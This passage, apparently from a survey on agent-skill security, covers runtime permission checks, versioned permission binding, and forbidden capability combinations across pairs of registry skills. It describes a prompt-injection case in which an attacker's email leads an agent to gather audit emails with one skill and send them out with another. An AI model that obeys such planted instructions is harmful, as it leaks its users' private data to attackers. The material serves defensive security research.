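Static analysis can't determine an address that a script will read from a file next week, but software that checks each request as it happens can see the address and compare it with a list. *SkillGuard* (2026) treats skills much as Android treats apps. A skill declares the permissions it needs, the user or system grants some of them, and the software checks each action against the grant. The design uses three principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975:

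- Least privilege: a skill gets only the permissions its current task requires.
- Complete mediation: every action passes the check.
- Fail-safe defaults: the software refuses whatever nobody has explicitly allowed.

Mediation was incomplete in the Deep Agents test, where a script got around a rule by using the shell.

Skills often do more than a task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) reports 279 such actions in tests of 95 skills that it had selected for repair. A permission can also remain in force after the code it was meant for has changed. For example, if a manager allows version 3 of `find_order` to read customer records, that permission may persist after an update changes a function that `find_order` calls. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClosureBound, a system that ties each permission to the exact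 version of a skill and everything it depends on, and checks that these match both when the skill loads and when it acts. The same paper mentions SIGIL, which translates written skills into programs with typed interfaces that software can enforce. This would let software check skills written in prose, provided the translation is correct.

Runtime checks can also enforce the parts of the `search_reviews` contract that depend on the page, such as the requirement that the caller supply the right search box.

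Enforcing limits while a skill runs can leave its task half done, a problem that a proof in advance avoids. For example, the software may stop a skill after it has issued a refund but before it has messaged the customer, or the reverse. Enforcement also can't show before the first run that the skill can finish its task within its permissions. And the checks enforce only the rules that someone has written, most of which concern one action at a time.

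### When permitted skills leak data together

Suppose a company's policy is that no skill may both read files and send data over the network. Skill A only reads files, and skill B only sends data. Each complies with the policy, but an agent with both can do what the policy was meant to prevent. In symbols, with F the forbidden combination:

- F = {read files, send data}
- F ⊄ capabilities(A) and F ⊄ capabilities(B)
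- F ⊆ capabilities(A) ∪ capabilities(B)

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, defined ten forbidden combinations and checked 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry for them. Individually, 651 skills contained none, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills contained a forbidden combination when the two skills were taken together.

Most of these alarms were false. Two models assessed a sample of 200 matches, which a person then reviewed, and the weighted share of real risks was 18.2% (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). With an added assumption about how matches overlap, this implies real risks in about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600 pairs in one registry, all of which a checker that examines one skill at a time would miss.

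A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily lead to harm. In one experiment, a user directly asked the agent to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did both in 36 of 39 trials and only the download in the other three. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, the agent complied most often (17 of 18 trials) when it had no skills installed. The combination of skills therefore didn't make the agent comply in this experiment, and which model was used mattered more.

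The skills matter more when they provide the only route for the data. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that had one skill for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email to any address. An attacker sent a message asking for the audit-related emails and named the sending skill to use. In outline, the agent then did the following:

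| Step | Skill | Within the skill's permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox, including the attacker's message | `outlook-plus` | Yes |
| Follow the attacker's request and collect the audit emails | None; the model does this itself | No skill's permissions apply |
| Send the collected text to the attacker | `cold-email-engine` | Yes |

Neither skill was malicious. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the attack, the agent sent nothing. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

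A separate proof for each skill would not have prevented the leak, because both skills did exactly what they declared. Metere lists leaks between skills among the attacks that his method eliminates, since one skill can't use another's permissions. But here the model read text with one email skill and pasted it into the other, and neither skill used the other's permissions. Bhardwaj leaves the analysis of combinations of skills to future work.

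To stop this leak, the software would have to track where data goes as well as check permissions. For example, it could mark everything from the inbox as private and refuse to send private text to an address that the user hadn't named. But once the model has read the inbox, anything it writes could contain part of it, perhaps reworded. A sound checker has to treat everything the model writes after that as private, so it would also block a harmless reply to a customer unless the user approved the address.
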